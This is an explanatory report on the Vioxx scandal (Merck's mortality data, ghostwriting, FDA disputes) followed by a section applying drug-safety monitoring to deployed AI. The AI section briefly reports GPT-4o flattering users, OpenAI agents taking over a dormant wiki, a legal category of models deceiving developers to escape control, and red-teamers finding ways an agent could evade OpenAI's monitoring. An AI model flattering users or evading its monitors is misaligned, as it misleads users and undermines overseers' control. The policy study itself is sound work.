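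Psaty and Kronmal mainly criticize Merck for leaving out deaths that occurred after patients stopped treatment. This omission explains why the FDA's version of study 078 has six fewer deaths on rofecoxib but the same number on placebo. In study 091, Merck instead included the three months after the trial ended, which added five deaths on placebo and only one on rofecoxib. Merck may have had a reason for each rule, but both narrowed the gap in deaths between rofecoxib and placebo, and the FDA did not have the internal analysis for comparison.

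In December 2001 the FDA wrote to Merck that significantly more patients had died on rofecoxib in study 091, and asked whether the safety board and ethics committees overseeing study 078 knew. Merck answered that study 078 had no safety board. It had not told the ethics committees because it did not believe there was a safety issue and thought the differences were most likely due to chance. It also wanted to keep its staff from learning which patients were on which drug. Independent safety boards exist to solve that problem, since their members can see the results while everyone running the trial stays blind.

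Study 078 continued for about two more years, during which another 20 patients died on rofecoxib and 12 on placebo. The FDA received the fuller count in 2003. When Merck published the two trials in 2004 and 2005, the articles mentioned deaths without any statistical test and described rofecoxib as well tolerated.

Merck said in a press release that the accusation of misrepresentation was "just plain wrong" and that it had given the FDA complete mortality data. The FDA did have the complete data by 2003, but the complaint was about 2001. According to CBS News, Merck also said that some of the deaths, such as those from car accidents, poisonings and infections, had nothing to do with rofecoxib.

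The argument about causes has some force. In study 078, 12 patients died more than 48 weeks after they stopped treatment, 11 of them from the rofecoxib group. It is hard to see how a painkiller could kill someone almost a year after the last dose, so chance probably accounts for part of the excess. But Kronmal attributed 21 deaths on rofecoxib and 6 on placebo to heart disease, which Merck already had reason to look for after VIGOR. The April 2001 analysis justified giving the data to independent experts at once, even though it did not prove that the drug was killing people. Psaty and Kronmal believe such experts would have stopped study 078 early, partly because patients on rofecoxib were also more likely to be diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease, which the drug was supposed to prevent.

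### Who wrote the articles

ADVANTAGE was the three-month osteoarthritis trial that Merck sent to the FDA after VIGOR. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* (McHenry, 2010) quotes Jeffrey Lisse, first author of the 2003 article on the trial, as saying that Merck designed, paid for and ran it. Merck also wrote the first draft of the article, then sent it to him for editing. The article omitted some of the deaths. When asked about one of them, Lisse said he had relied on the cardiovascular data Merck presented to him.

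The *New York Times* reported in April 2005 that a Merck scientist had judged that patient, a 73-year-old woman, to have probably died of a heart attack, and that a senior colleague preferred to call the cause unknown so as not to raise concerns. Doctors often can't establish why someone died suddenly at home, so "unknown" can be an honest answer, but avoiding concern is a bad reason for choosing it. The newspaper said the article reported five heart attacks on rofecoxib and one on naproxen, and that including three more cardiac deaths made the count eight to one. With groups of equal size, the P value is about 0.22 for five to one and about 0.04 for eight to one.

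Lisse's account fits a wider pattern of guest authorship (naming someone who didn't do enough of the work) and ghostwriting (leaving out someone who did the work). Joseph Ross and colleagues described this pattern in a second *JAMA* paper, published alongside Psaty and Kronmal's. They found documents showing that Merck employees drafted trial reports and then recruited academics, who were often listed as first author. Marketing staff also planned review articles and hired companies to write them. Only half of 72 published reviews disclosed that Merck had sponsored the article or paid the author. McHenry puts the price of a ghostwritten manuscript at $18,000 to $40,000.

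Merck's research chief, Peter Kim, said the outside authors were closely involved in the trials. Steven Ferris of New York University, one of the *JAMA* paper's examples, said he had played a substantial part in writing his article, according to *Studies suggest drugmaker skewed clinical trial reports* (2008) in American Medical News. A writer for The Rheumatologist searched the same documents and confirmed some of the ghostwriting, but also found people the paper had wrongly implicated. The only document that mentioned one of them was an unrelated grant request, sent to a different company, that cited an article of his.

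These errors make it unsafe to assume that every named author did something wrong, but they don't affect the cases that the same writer confirmed. A company's scientists often know a trial better than anyone else, so having them write the first draft isn't necessarily harmful. But an academic's name can mislead readers into thinking that someone independent has checked the data. By Schnitzer's and Lisse's own accounts, that had not fully happened with either VIGOR or ADVANTAGE.

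### Marketing, research money and pressure on critics

Gurkipal Singh, the Stanford physician who testified to the Senate Finance Committee, had read the Merck documents it obtained. He said that in e-mails from early 1997, Merck scientists discussed leaving people with weak hearts out of a trial. One warned that if the trial also excluded aspirin, patients on rofecoxib might have more heart attacks, which would "kill the drug". Singh concluded that Merck had put marketing ahead of safety. The e-mail is compatible with Gilmartin's account that Merck then expected only a protective effect from the older drugs, but the company had still foreseen both the result of VIGOR and the damage it could do to the drug.

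A later slide for senior executives is harder to defend. Merck was considering a trial designed to measure heart risk, and the slide read "no compelling marketing need for such a study". Singh added that Merck announced a trial of 30,000 patients in November 2001 but never started it. Merck still planned to examine heart risk by pooling data from its three trials of new uses for the drug, but it would have no answer until those trials produced their data.

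Merck spent $160 million in a year advertising rofecoxib to the public. In September 2001, the FDA sent the company a warning letter objecting to a press release about the drug's heart safety, promotional talks by a doctor speaking for Merck, and claims by its sales staff. The letter is stronger evidence than an e-mail because a regulator had compared specific statements with the data. However, the label then still contained no warning about the heart attacks in VIGOR, so doctors who relied on the label could not easily see what was wrong with the promotion.

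Singh used to give lectures sponsored by Merck. After VIGOR, he repeatedly asked the company for data on blood pressure and heart failure. When none came, he added a slide of a man hiding under a blanket to represent the missing data. He testified that he was then warned that Louis Sherwood, a Merck vice-president, could make life very difficult for him. Sherwood also called his superiors at Stanford to complain, according to his testimony. Stanford protested to Gilmartin, who stopped the threats at once. Singh said Merck had answered his requests promptly ever since. Gilmartin told the senators that Merck had only corrected misleading statements about its drug.

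Gilmartin also said that Merck had promptly disclosed the results of its studies. Senator Grassley asked about a study that Merck had commissioned from the research company Ingenix. It found a 35% higher risk of acute heart problems on rofecoxib, and according to Grassley, Merck had the result by November 2003. A year after that date, Gilmartin replied that he did not know the findings and that the researchers had only recently submitted them for publication. A year is a long time to hold back a safety finding on a drug with two million current users, even if such a delay is not unusual in academic publishing.

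Research funding may also have influenced the evidence on naproxen. When Jüni and colleagues pooled 11 observational studies, those that Merck had funded reported more protection from naproxen than the others (P = 0.001). The difference was weaker when they compared naproxen only with similar painkillers (P = 0.056). Eleven studies are too few to tell whether Merck funded researchers whose methods tended to favour its explanation of VIGOR or whether the studies differed for unrelated reasons.

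### Merck's defence, the lawsuits and the guilty plea

Heinley (2006), in *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, wrote for the company that any suggestion of improper conduct was "simply false" and that its marketing had been balanced and accurate. John Martin, a former federal judge whom Merck's board had commissioned to investigate, concluded in September 2006 that the company's executives and scientists had acted with integrity and had sincerely believed that naproxen explained the VIGOR results. Martin could see more of Merck's files than any outside critic, but the company paid for his work while it faced thousands of lawsuits. His main finding was also limited to good faith, and people can sincerely believe an explanation that suits their employer without testing it properly.

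By the end of 2005, Merck faced about 9,200 lawsuits in the United States, and the number later reached roughly 27,000. Merck won most of the cases that went to trial, partly because it is very hard to show why one particular person had a heart attack. If a drug multiplies the risk by $RR$, the share of users' heart attacks that would not have happened without it is

$$\frac{RR-1}{RR}$$

The relative risk of 1.92 in the APPROVe trial implies a 48% probability that the drug caused a given user's heart attack. An American civil court usually asks whether the drug was more likely than not the cause, so a patient who relied on that figure alone would narrowly lose. Across thousands of patients, however, the same figure implies that the drug caused nearly half of the heart attacks.

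In November 2007, Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the rofecoxib claims, a figure included in Fierce Pharma's report on the ghostwriting. This was slightly less than two years of rofecoxib sales at the 2003 rate. Merck did not admit fault. To qualify, claimants had to show that they had received at least 30 pills and had a heart attack or stroke within 14 days of taking the drug.

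In November 2011 Merck agreed to plead guilty to one misdemeanour, promoting rofecoxib for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA approved that use in April 2002. It paid a fine of about $322 million. No criminal court found that Merck had concealed heart attacks. The company paid a further $628 million to settle civil claims, including allegations that its representatives had made misleading statements about the drug's heart safety. Merck did not admit those allegations.

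### The critics' interests

Several of Merck's critics also had money at stake. Kronmal analysed the Alzheimer's data while working for a plaintiff's lawyer, and Merck pointed out that paid consultants to plaintiffs had written the ghostwriting paper. James Wright, who criticised the *New England Journal* for its slow response, was an expert witness for five law firms. Graham told senators that Wayne Ray, a co-author of his Kaiser study, had been a paid consultant to Pfizer, which sold celecoxib, the drug that did better than rofecoxib in that study. Graham said he had not known about the consulting when he invited Ray to join.

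These payments are a reason to check the critics' judgments, such as Kronmal's decision about which deaths to attribute to heart disease. They matter much less for facts that anyone can verify. A Merck statistician produced the count of 34 deaths against 12, and Merck disputed its meaning but not the numbers. The critics got access to the documents through the same lawsuits that paid them.

### The dispute inside the FDA

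In August 2004 Graham prepared a poster on his Kaiser study for a conference in France, concluding that doctors should not prescribe high doses of rofecoxib. Graham and Sandra Kweder, who spoke for the FDA, later gave senators different accounts of the weeks that followed.

| Issue | Graham | Kweder |
|---|---|---|
| The poster | Managers pressed him to change his conclusions and threatened to stop him presenting | Scientists in both offices reviewed a draft from 11 August, and he presented it on 24 August |
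| The findings | They showed a danger that called for a ban on high doses | They did not appear to differ from those of earlier studies |
| Concern before the withdrawal | At a meeting on 22 September, no manager thought there was a safety issue to deal with, and one called his study "a scientific rumor" | After the 2002 label change, the FDA kept reviewing reports and new studies |
| Publication | Managers would not clear a paper that a leading journal had accepted | He submitted his draft report for full review on 30 September |
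| The two offices | The office that approves drugs resists evidence against them, and safety managers try to please it | The offices work closely together, and disagreement is part of science |

Kweder's dates do not contradict Graham's claim that managers pressed him, since they could have done so and still let him travel. His claim is also supported by an e-mail in which the director of the Office of New Drugs suggested that he change his conclusions because the FDA was "not contemplating" a warning against high doses. Evidence should determine policy, not the other way round. In the director's defence, doctors might have mistaken an FDA scientist's advice for the agency's position, but the FDA could have dealt with that by adding a disclaimer.

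A similar dispute arose over publication. Senator Hatch thought it reasonable for an agency to review its employees' papers before they appeared. Graham answered that the FDA had two conflicting policies, one of which allowed him to publish with a disclaimer if he did not receive clearance. Grassley then produced minutes of an October 2004 call, which recorded that Merck would critique Graham's unpublished paper for the agency. Kweder said she had not been involved, but that the company knew its drug well and its assessment would be of interest. Merck could therefore comment on the study before other scientists were able to read it.

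The two witnesses, Kweder and Graham, agreed that the Office of New Drugs made the final decisions about drugs already on sale. Graham called this an inherent conflict of interest, because officials who restrict a drug may have to admit that they were wrong to approve it. He wanted an independent safety office with the power to act. Kweder thought the existing system worked very well but did not object to an independent office.

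The best argument against separation is that the reviewers who approved a drug know its benefits, while a separate office might get credit for every harm it prevented but no blame when patients lost a useful treatment. Independence might also achieve less than Graham hoped. By his account, the second greatest obstacle was the management of the safety office itself, and new reporting lines would not have changed those managers' views.

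### User fees and outside advisers

Companies pay fees towards the FDA's drug reviews, and critics inferred that the agency had come to treat the companies as clients. Kweder replied that an inspector general's report had found that the share of drugs later withdrawn had stayed at 2.7% for decades, before and after the fees began. That is evidence against a large fall in approval standards, but the rate could also have stayed steady if standards had weakened and the FDA had become more reluctant to withdraw drugs, as Graham alleged.

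The fees had a more obvious effect on what the FDA could afford. For the first ten years, the agency could spend them on reviewing new drugs but not on monitoring drugs after approval. Companies were paying for faster approvals, while the safety office had to compete for money from Congress. This would have weakened safety monitoring even if no official had wanted to please a company.

In February 2005 the FDA asked 32 outside advisers about rofecoxib and two similar drugs, both sold by Pfizer. They voted 17 to 15 to let rofecoxib return to the market and 17 to 13 to keep valdecoxib (Bextra) on sale. The *New York Times* then reported that ten of the advisers had financial ties to the companies involved. Those ten had voted 9 to 1 in favour of each drug. Without their votes, the results would have been 14 to 8 against rofecoxib and 12 to 8 against valdecoxib.

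If ties were unrelated to votes, ten randomly chosen members would have supported a drug that strongly only about one time in a hundred. Experts who already think well of these drugs may be more willing to work for their makers, so this doesn't show that money changed anyone's mind. Either way, the FDA had assembled a panel more favourable to the drugs than one without such ties would have been. The agency went against the vote on valdecoxib and asked Pfizer to withdraw it that April, and rofecoxib never returned to the market.

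### The journals

Drug companies buy reprints of favourable articles for their sales staff to give to doctors. McHenry writes that orders of tens of thousands are common, and that some journals depend on the income. In May 2006 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the *New England Journal* had sold more than 900,000 reprints of the VIGOR article, most of them to Merck, for an estimated $700,000 or more. A correction would have made the article less useful as a sales aid.

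The journal's editors learned of the three missing heart attacks in 2001, after the FDA posted them on its website that February. Wright repeated the information in a newsletter in January 2002. The editors published nothing about it until December 2005. They said they had believed the heart attacks happened too late for the authors to include them. That is a good reason not to suspect the authors of misconduct, but it doesn't explain why the editors let doctors keep relying on the old count for nearly five years when they knew of a more complete one.

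Nobody has shown that reprint income caused the delay. Schnitzer suspected a different motive, because the expression of concern appeared during a prominent trial over rofecoxib and after plaintiffs' lawyers had subpoenaed an editor. He also complained that the journal had given the lead author only a day's notice. The editors said they had followed international guidelines and that the original article should have given about equal space to stomach and heart risks. The journal's reviewers could have asked for that in 2000, because even the figures in the submitted article showed a fourfold difference in heart attacks.

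*JAMA*'s editors responded to the ghostwriting scandal with an 11-point plan. They wanted journals to publish every author's financial ties, and said companies should not have the main role in collecting data, analysing it and writing the article. They also wanted to bar drug companies from funding medical education. *The Rheumatologist* noted that the same issue of *JAMA* carried several pages of drug advertisements, including one on the back cover.

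### What changed after 2004

Trial registration was the first major reform. From 2005, leading journals refused to publish new trials unless the researchers had registered them before enrolling patients. Registration makes it harder to hide a trial or change its main outcome afterwards. The 2007 Act made registration compulsory for most trials beyond the earliest phase and required companies to post results, including deaths and serious adverse events, in a public database.

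Compliance has been poor. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that researchers had posted results for 41% of trials within the one-year deadline and for 64% overall. Drug companies did better than universities. Even full compliance would not have settled the argument over the Alzheimer's deaths, because a company can still choose how long to follow patients who have stopped taking its drug.

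In September 2006 the Institute of Medicine recommended that the FDA's safety staff share authority with the Office of New Drugs over drugs already on sale, and that most members of each advisory committee have no significant ties to the companies affected. Congress only partly followed this advice in 2007. Besides giving the FDA its new powers over labels and studies, it let the agency spend user fees on safety throughout a drug's life and added $225 million for that purpose over five years. It also limited how often the FDA could excuse advisers' conflicts of interest, but repealed the limit in 2012. The 2007 law gave FDA scientists a right that would have helped Graham, allowing them to submit a paper with a disclaimer if their managers had not responded within 30 days.

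Congress did not create an independent safety office. The FDA promised its safety staff an equal voice in decisions, but the Office of New Drugs kept the formal authority that Graham had objected to. Companies still design, pay for and analyse most trials of their own drugs. Since 2014 the public has been able to look up what companies pay American doctors, but this disclosure does not remove the conflicts of interest.

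The FDA now depends more on industry money than it did when rofecoxib was on sale. Industry fees pay for about two-thirds of its work on human drugs, and in the 2026 fiscal year a company paid about $4.7 million to submit an application with clinical data. The current fee law expires in September 2027, so Congress must renew it or find the money elsewhere. This gives the agency a strong interest in staying on good terms with the industry during negotiations. Public funding, the alternative, has its own risks. In 2025 the health department cut about 3,500 FDA jobs. It said the cuts would not affect drug reviewers, but reviewers rely on colleagues who manage data, travel and meetings.

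The FDA has also changed how it uses outside advisers. In April 2025 it said it would stop company employees from serving on advisory committees wherever the law allowed. These employees had no vote on drug committees, so the change did not address voting members' ties to companies, the kind that mattered in 2005. The agency has also held panels outside the formal committee system and its rules on conflicts and public notice. One met in July 2025 to discuss hormone treatment for menopause, and critics complained that the FDA had invited mostly supporters of the treatment. That November, without consulting an advisory committee, the agency announced that it would remove most of the boxed warning it had added after the Women's Health Initiative.

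## Revising limits on deployed AI with field data

Like drug companies, AI developers test a product before release and discover some of its harms only when millions of people use it. Evidence from ordinary use, called field data, can then justify changing a deployment limit, which is a restriction on who may use an AI system, what they may use it for, or which of its capabilities are available. Several groups of researchers want AI companies and regulators to use drug-safety methods to revise these limits, and some duties to report AI incidents are already law. AI companies can measure use more exactly than drug companies can, and they can undo a release much faster. But regulators have not settled which harms to count, and usually only the company can see the data.

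### The case for drug-style monitoring

In 2021 a researcher named Embi proposed the word "algorithmovigilance" for monitoring the harms of algorithms in healthcare. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, suggested adapting five practices from drug safety:

- evaluating a system again after approval, with data from later dates, other hospitals and other kinds of clinic
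- letting patients, staff and developers report suspected errors, along with the software version and the events that led up to them
- using the same terms for data and models everywhere, so that analysts can combine reports
- testing whether the system really caused the error
- publishing known errors by seriousness and frequency, with a plainer version for patients

Testing for causes should be easier with AI than with drugs. Doctors rarely risk giving a patient a suspect drug again, but a developer can rerun a conversation as often as it likes without hurting anyone. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain request one time in 1,000, 3,000 reruns have a 95% chance of producing it at least once. The developer can also try the request on the previous version, or remove one component at a time, as Balendran and colleagues recommend. These tests can show what caused the answer, but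 not whether it harmed the person who read it.

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) argues for adverse event reporting on general-purpose AI, models that can do many tasks, like those behind ChatGPT. It argues that nobody can foresee every use of such a model, that companies know far more about the risks than regulators do, and that regulators have little money. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Amazon invested $4 billion in the AI company Anthropic. A reporting system would be fairly cheap because existing agencies could run much of it. The FDA, for example, could collect reports on AI in medical devices.

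The proposal would require developers to report a narrow set of severe events, such as security breaches and safety-critical failures, and anyone could report other harms voluntarily. A broader requirement might bury serious reports under trivial ones. Companies that reported promptly would get some protection from penalties, much as pilots who report a safety problem through NASA's aviation reporting system are protected from licence suspension.

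This is a sensible start, but it has the main weakness of spontaneous drug reports. It would probably catch an AI equivalent of thalidomide but miss an equivalent of rofecoxib's heart attacks. If a chatbot made depression slightly more common among its heaviest users, few people would think to report it.

Two papers from 2026 focus on slower harms of this kind. *Alignment Plausibility* (2026) argues that developers of language models watch mainly for acute dangers such as suicide and self-harm. It calls for following patients over time and filing adverse event reports even for subtle harms. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, call drug surveillance the closest model for harms that build up over months, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They want outside evaluators to monitor systems after release and the response to be stronger for more severe harms. They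 also want separate tests for different age groups, because most testing assumes a typical adult. They cite a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA have a plan for surveillance after release. Both papers are proposals, so the evidence that such monitoring would prevent injuries still comes from other industries.

### Legal duties to report and monitor

As of December 2026, the European Union's AI Act had separate reporting duties for general-purpose models and for high-risk AI systems, a category that included some medical devices. Article 73 contained the duty for high-risk systems. California and New York had narrower laws on the most advanced models.

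| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | "Without undue delay" | Applies since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Formally applies since August 2026; little effect before December 2027 |
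| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Applies since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours | Due to apply from January 2027 |

Article 73 has little effect yet because the European Union's July 2026 amendment to the Act postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, though not Article 73 itself. Those rules now take effect on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A system already on sale by then generally stays outside the Act unless its design later changes significantly, so Article 73 covers hardly anything sold today. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. Providers will also have to monitor their systems under a written plan, for which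 the European Commission must publish a template by 2 September 2027.

Once Article 73 takes effect, a provider will have to report as soon as it finds a "reasonable likelihood" that its system caused a serious incident. This threshold resembles the standard of reasonable evidence for drug warnings. The provider will then have to investigate and take corrective action, and the national authority will have seven days from the report to take appropriate measures. US drug law sets no comparable deadline for responding to a safety signal.

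The laws differ most in which incidents they count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions. In the EU, a serious incident is a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The EU definition excludes near misses. California's law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and New York has adopted the same list. Three of them require death, injury or the harm from a catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to escape control, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A state would learn of a danger before anyone was hurt only through reports of this fourth kind. A chatbot encouraging one user's suicide would probably not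 count as an incident in either state.

### Three cases

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and many of them complained publicly. By 27 April the company had decided this behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

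OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that some expert testers felt before release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, and users seemed to like the new version when it was compared with the old one. A trial can only detect the harms it measures, and this comparison measured approval, which flattery tends to win. OpenAI said afterwards that it would let behavioural problems block a release even when the numbers looked good. The company made every decision itself, and the update lasted less than a week.

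In the second case, a regulator imposed the limit. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways. Several cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. According to Carscoops, Waymo had issued two safety recalls by the end of the month, one of which still had no fix.

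Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) also reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which found that Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, a relative risk of 0.18. This finding is compatible with the case for the freeway bar. Suppose the cars met a closed freeway once every million miles and mishandled one closure in ten. They would make about 27 mistakes in 270 million miles, and if none of them hurt anyone, the injury figures would not change. Judging this danger requires the rate of mistakes per closure the cars met, not per mile.

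California's bar works like a contraindication, since it keeps the product out of the situation where the danger appeared and allows other uses. The state acted on near misses rather than waiting for an injury. The bar could still do harm if passengers switched to human drivers who crash more often on freeways. Checking this would require crash rates for freeways, since an average over all roads could hide the difference.

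The third case shows how slowly information can reach a regulator. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, took over a dormant German wiki and filled it with their messages. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders knew for weeks before saying anything publicly. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received a serious incident report, but did not say when or under which article.

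Hennis points out that the event hardly fits the legal definition, since nobody died and no infrastructure failed, so OpenAI may have reported more than it had to. It had signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which makes reporting easier because a report under the code "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Signatories should also consider near misses when they reassess risks. One of the code's suggested monitoring methods, watching public forums for patterns of use, might have exposed the agents on the wiki.

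According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. In early December, more than six months after the agents' activity began, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned formal investigations of both companies.

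### Matching drug measures to AI measures

| Drug measure | AI counterpart | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Safety communication | Public notice of a failure | Users may ignore it, and attackers may learn from it |
| Warning or contraindication | Usage rule, with or without a filter that enforces it | Users can break the rule; filters block harmless requests |
| Restricted-use program | Gated access, with identity checks, approved users and logging | Delays legitimate users |
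| Smaller pills or packs | Disabled feature or cap on use | Every user loses the feature, including those who used it safely |
| Withdrawal | Rollback to an earlier version, or shutdown | Works only while the company runs the model itself |

AI companies have much more power to enforce a usage rule than drug regulators have to enforce a label, because the companies can build the rule into the product. Sidhu and colleagues describe how providers use automatic classifiers to screen requests and answers in real time, then check suspicious ones more thoroughly.

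Dangerous requests are rare, so even an accurate filter can block far more harmless conversations than dangerous ones. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of those but also blocks one harmless conversation in 1,000. In 100 million conversations, it would stop 950 dangerous ones and about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the blocked conversations would be dangerous. That may be a reasonable tradeoff if the 950 people wanted help with a weapon, but it is a bad one if many of the 100,000 were asking about their medication. Gated access can reduce the number of harmless conversations blocked, because the company can apply a looser filter to doctors whose identity it has checked.

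Drug warnings, such as those recommending liver tests for patients taking troglitazone, work only if doctors and patients act on them. But a company can disable a feature or restore an old version of a hosted AI model without users having to do anything.

### What the drug lessons would require

Rofecoxib had no preset trigger, meaning no result that would automatically lead to an agreed action. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* recommends writing a monitoring plan before releasing an AI system, with alert thresholds, named responsible people and criteria for rolling the system back. To set a threshold, the developer would have to choose a measure and a number.

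Suppose checks usually find 20 seriously harmful replies a day in 10 million conversations. A trigger of 30 a day would go off by chance about once every 46 days, and staff might learn to ignore it. A trigger of 40 would give a false alarm about once in 50 years. If an update doubled the rate of harmful replies, it would still go off within two days about three times in four. The calculation assumes that the checks are accurate and that harmful replies occur independently.

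Automatic checks also miss problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A plan therefore needs a second trigger based on complaints, such as those that exposed the flattery in GPT-4o.

Incident counts mean little without a measure of how much the systems were used. Williams and Scurrell cite the Stanford AI Index, which recorded 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. They take the rise as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can make it safe. But if use tripled in those two years, incidents relative to use fell by about a fifth. Greater press attention could also have raised the count.

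Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that a reporting system can't show the size of a risk without data on use. Developers already have these data, so a regulator could require them to report the number of users and conversations each quarter, by model version and type of use. If developers consider the totals a trade secret, the regulator could keep them confidential and publish only the rates.

Continuous pooling would require companies to combine evidence they now keep apart. The developer, the cloud host and the maker of an app may each see part of a failure, and *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) warns that separate data stores may limit monitoring across organisations. A regulator could avoid this problem by sending every company the same search to run on its own logs and collecting only the totals, as the FDA does with Sentinel. If five chatbots each reinforced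 users' delusions slightly more often than expected, the pooled data might be convincing even if no single company's data were. The companies would first have to agree on what counts as reinforcing a delusion. They would also need statistical methods that account for repeated looks at the data, such as those Gailmard and colleagues recommend from vaccine monitoring.

A separate decision-maker matters because people who approved a product have a reason to defend it. At an AI company, the managers who decide on release may also decide on rollback, and they want the revenue. At a minimum, the company could let a safety team roll back a model without the product team's consent.

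An outside regulator would be more independent. The Commission's AI Office does not approve general-purpose models before release, so it has no earlier approval to defend. For some high-risk systems, however, the 2026 amendment makes the AI Office responsible for assessments before sale and supervision afterwards. Outside bodies will carry out the assessments on the Commission's behalf. This is a milder version of the conflict Graham described at the FDA.

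Access to raw data would have helped the FDA in 2001, when it did not have Merck's internal count of deaths in the Alzheimer's trials. For the AI systems it supervises, the AI Office can demand access, order a company to preserve its records, inspect its offices and bring in outside experts. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover until the company cooperates.

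Two AI companies voluntarily gave outside evaluators internal access in 2026. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, much the same access as employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

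Inside access can reveal problems that published results would not. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes three weeks of tests by two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research. They found several ways for an AI agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. They also found that when the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, which train a model using rewards. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

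These arrangements still depend on the companies' consent. Their power to delay publication is the most worrying weakness, given how long the rofecoxib study Merck commissioned went unpublished. The reports would be easier to trust if delays had a fixed maximum and the text showed where the company had removed material. According to Reuters, six companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, but that commitment is voluntary too.

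AI companies could do far better than drug regulators at checking whether a limit worked. Suppose a company expects a new filter to halve the harmful replies in the earlier example. It could switch the filter on for a random half of its users for a week. With 35 million conversations in each group, it would expect about 70 harmful replies without the filter and 35 with it, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The study of iPLEDGE had too few pregnancies to give such a clear answer.

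Withholding the filter from half the users is hard to justify if the danger is severe or the filter is already known to work. Otherwise, a week's delay does little harm, and the company also learns how many harmless requests the filter blocks. But it can't tell from its logs whether frustrated users moved to a competitor's model with weaker safeguards.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

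Rofecoxib was the same molecule in 2004 as in 1999, so evidence about it accumulated for five years. AI companies often replace a model within months, and the GPT-4o update changed a model's behaviour without changing its name. If a harm takes a year of use to develop, the person affected may have used several versions, and researchers will struggle to tell which one caused it. A company that rolls back a model should therefore keep a copy of the faulty version. Similarly, Article 73 forbids a provider to alter a system during an investigation in a way that could obscure the cause without first telling the authorities.

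Harms from AI also lack agreed definitions. Doctors have standard criteria for a heart attack but none for emotional dependence on a chatbot. Sidhu and colleagues ask how to count harm from one model that affects many people. The GPT-4o update could count as one incident or as one for every user it misled. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes near misses, while the EU's legal definition excludes them, so the two would give different totals for the same year. Regulators could begin with deaths, hospital admissions and financial losses, which other fields already have ways to count, but they would then miss many psychological harms.

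Chat logs record exposure better than any data drug researchers ever had. A log contains every word the model wrote and when, whereas a prescription record can't even confirm that the patient took the drug. Logs are much worse at recording outcomes. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) describes detectors for eight risky features of chatbot replies, such as language that implies the chatbot has a body. According to the paper, these features describe the AI's behaviour, and only long-term studies can establish which patterns predict harm to users.

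Researchers would need people's permission to link their chats to their health records. Even with linked records, the results could be confounded, because people who are already depressed may talk to chatbots more. Randomly assigning users to different versions of a chatbot would avoid that problem, but only for harms that appear before the company replaces both versions.

Drug labels also list approved uses, but a general-purpose model has no equivalent list. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, write that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A model could be safe for writing software and harmful to a lonely teenager, so average harm across all users would be a poor measure of the risk in either case. Some users also try to cause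 harm, and a detailed notice about how someone bypassed an AI system's safeguards can help the next attacker, whereas a warning about a drug's side effects does not make the drug more dangerous. Companies may therefore need to fix such a flaw before they describe it publicly.

A company can quickly restore last week's version of a chatbot. Doing so for a few days is usually much less disruptive than withdrawing a drug, so it is reasonable at a lower probability of harm. However, a rollback may bring back flaws that the new version had fixed, and it may disrupt products that businesses have built around the new version.

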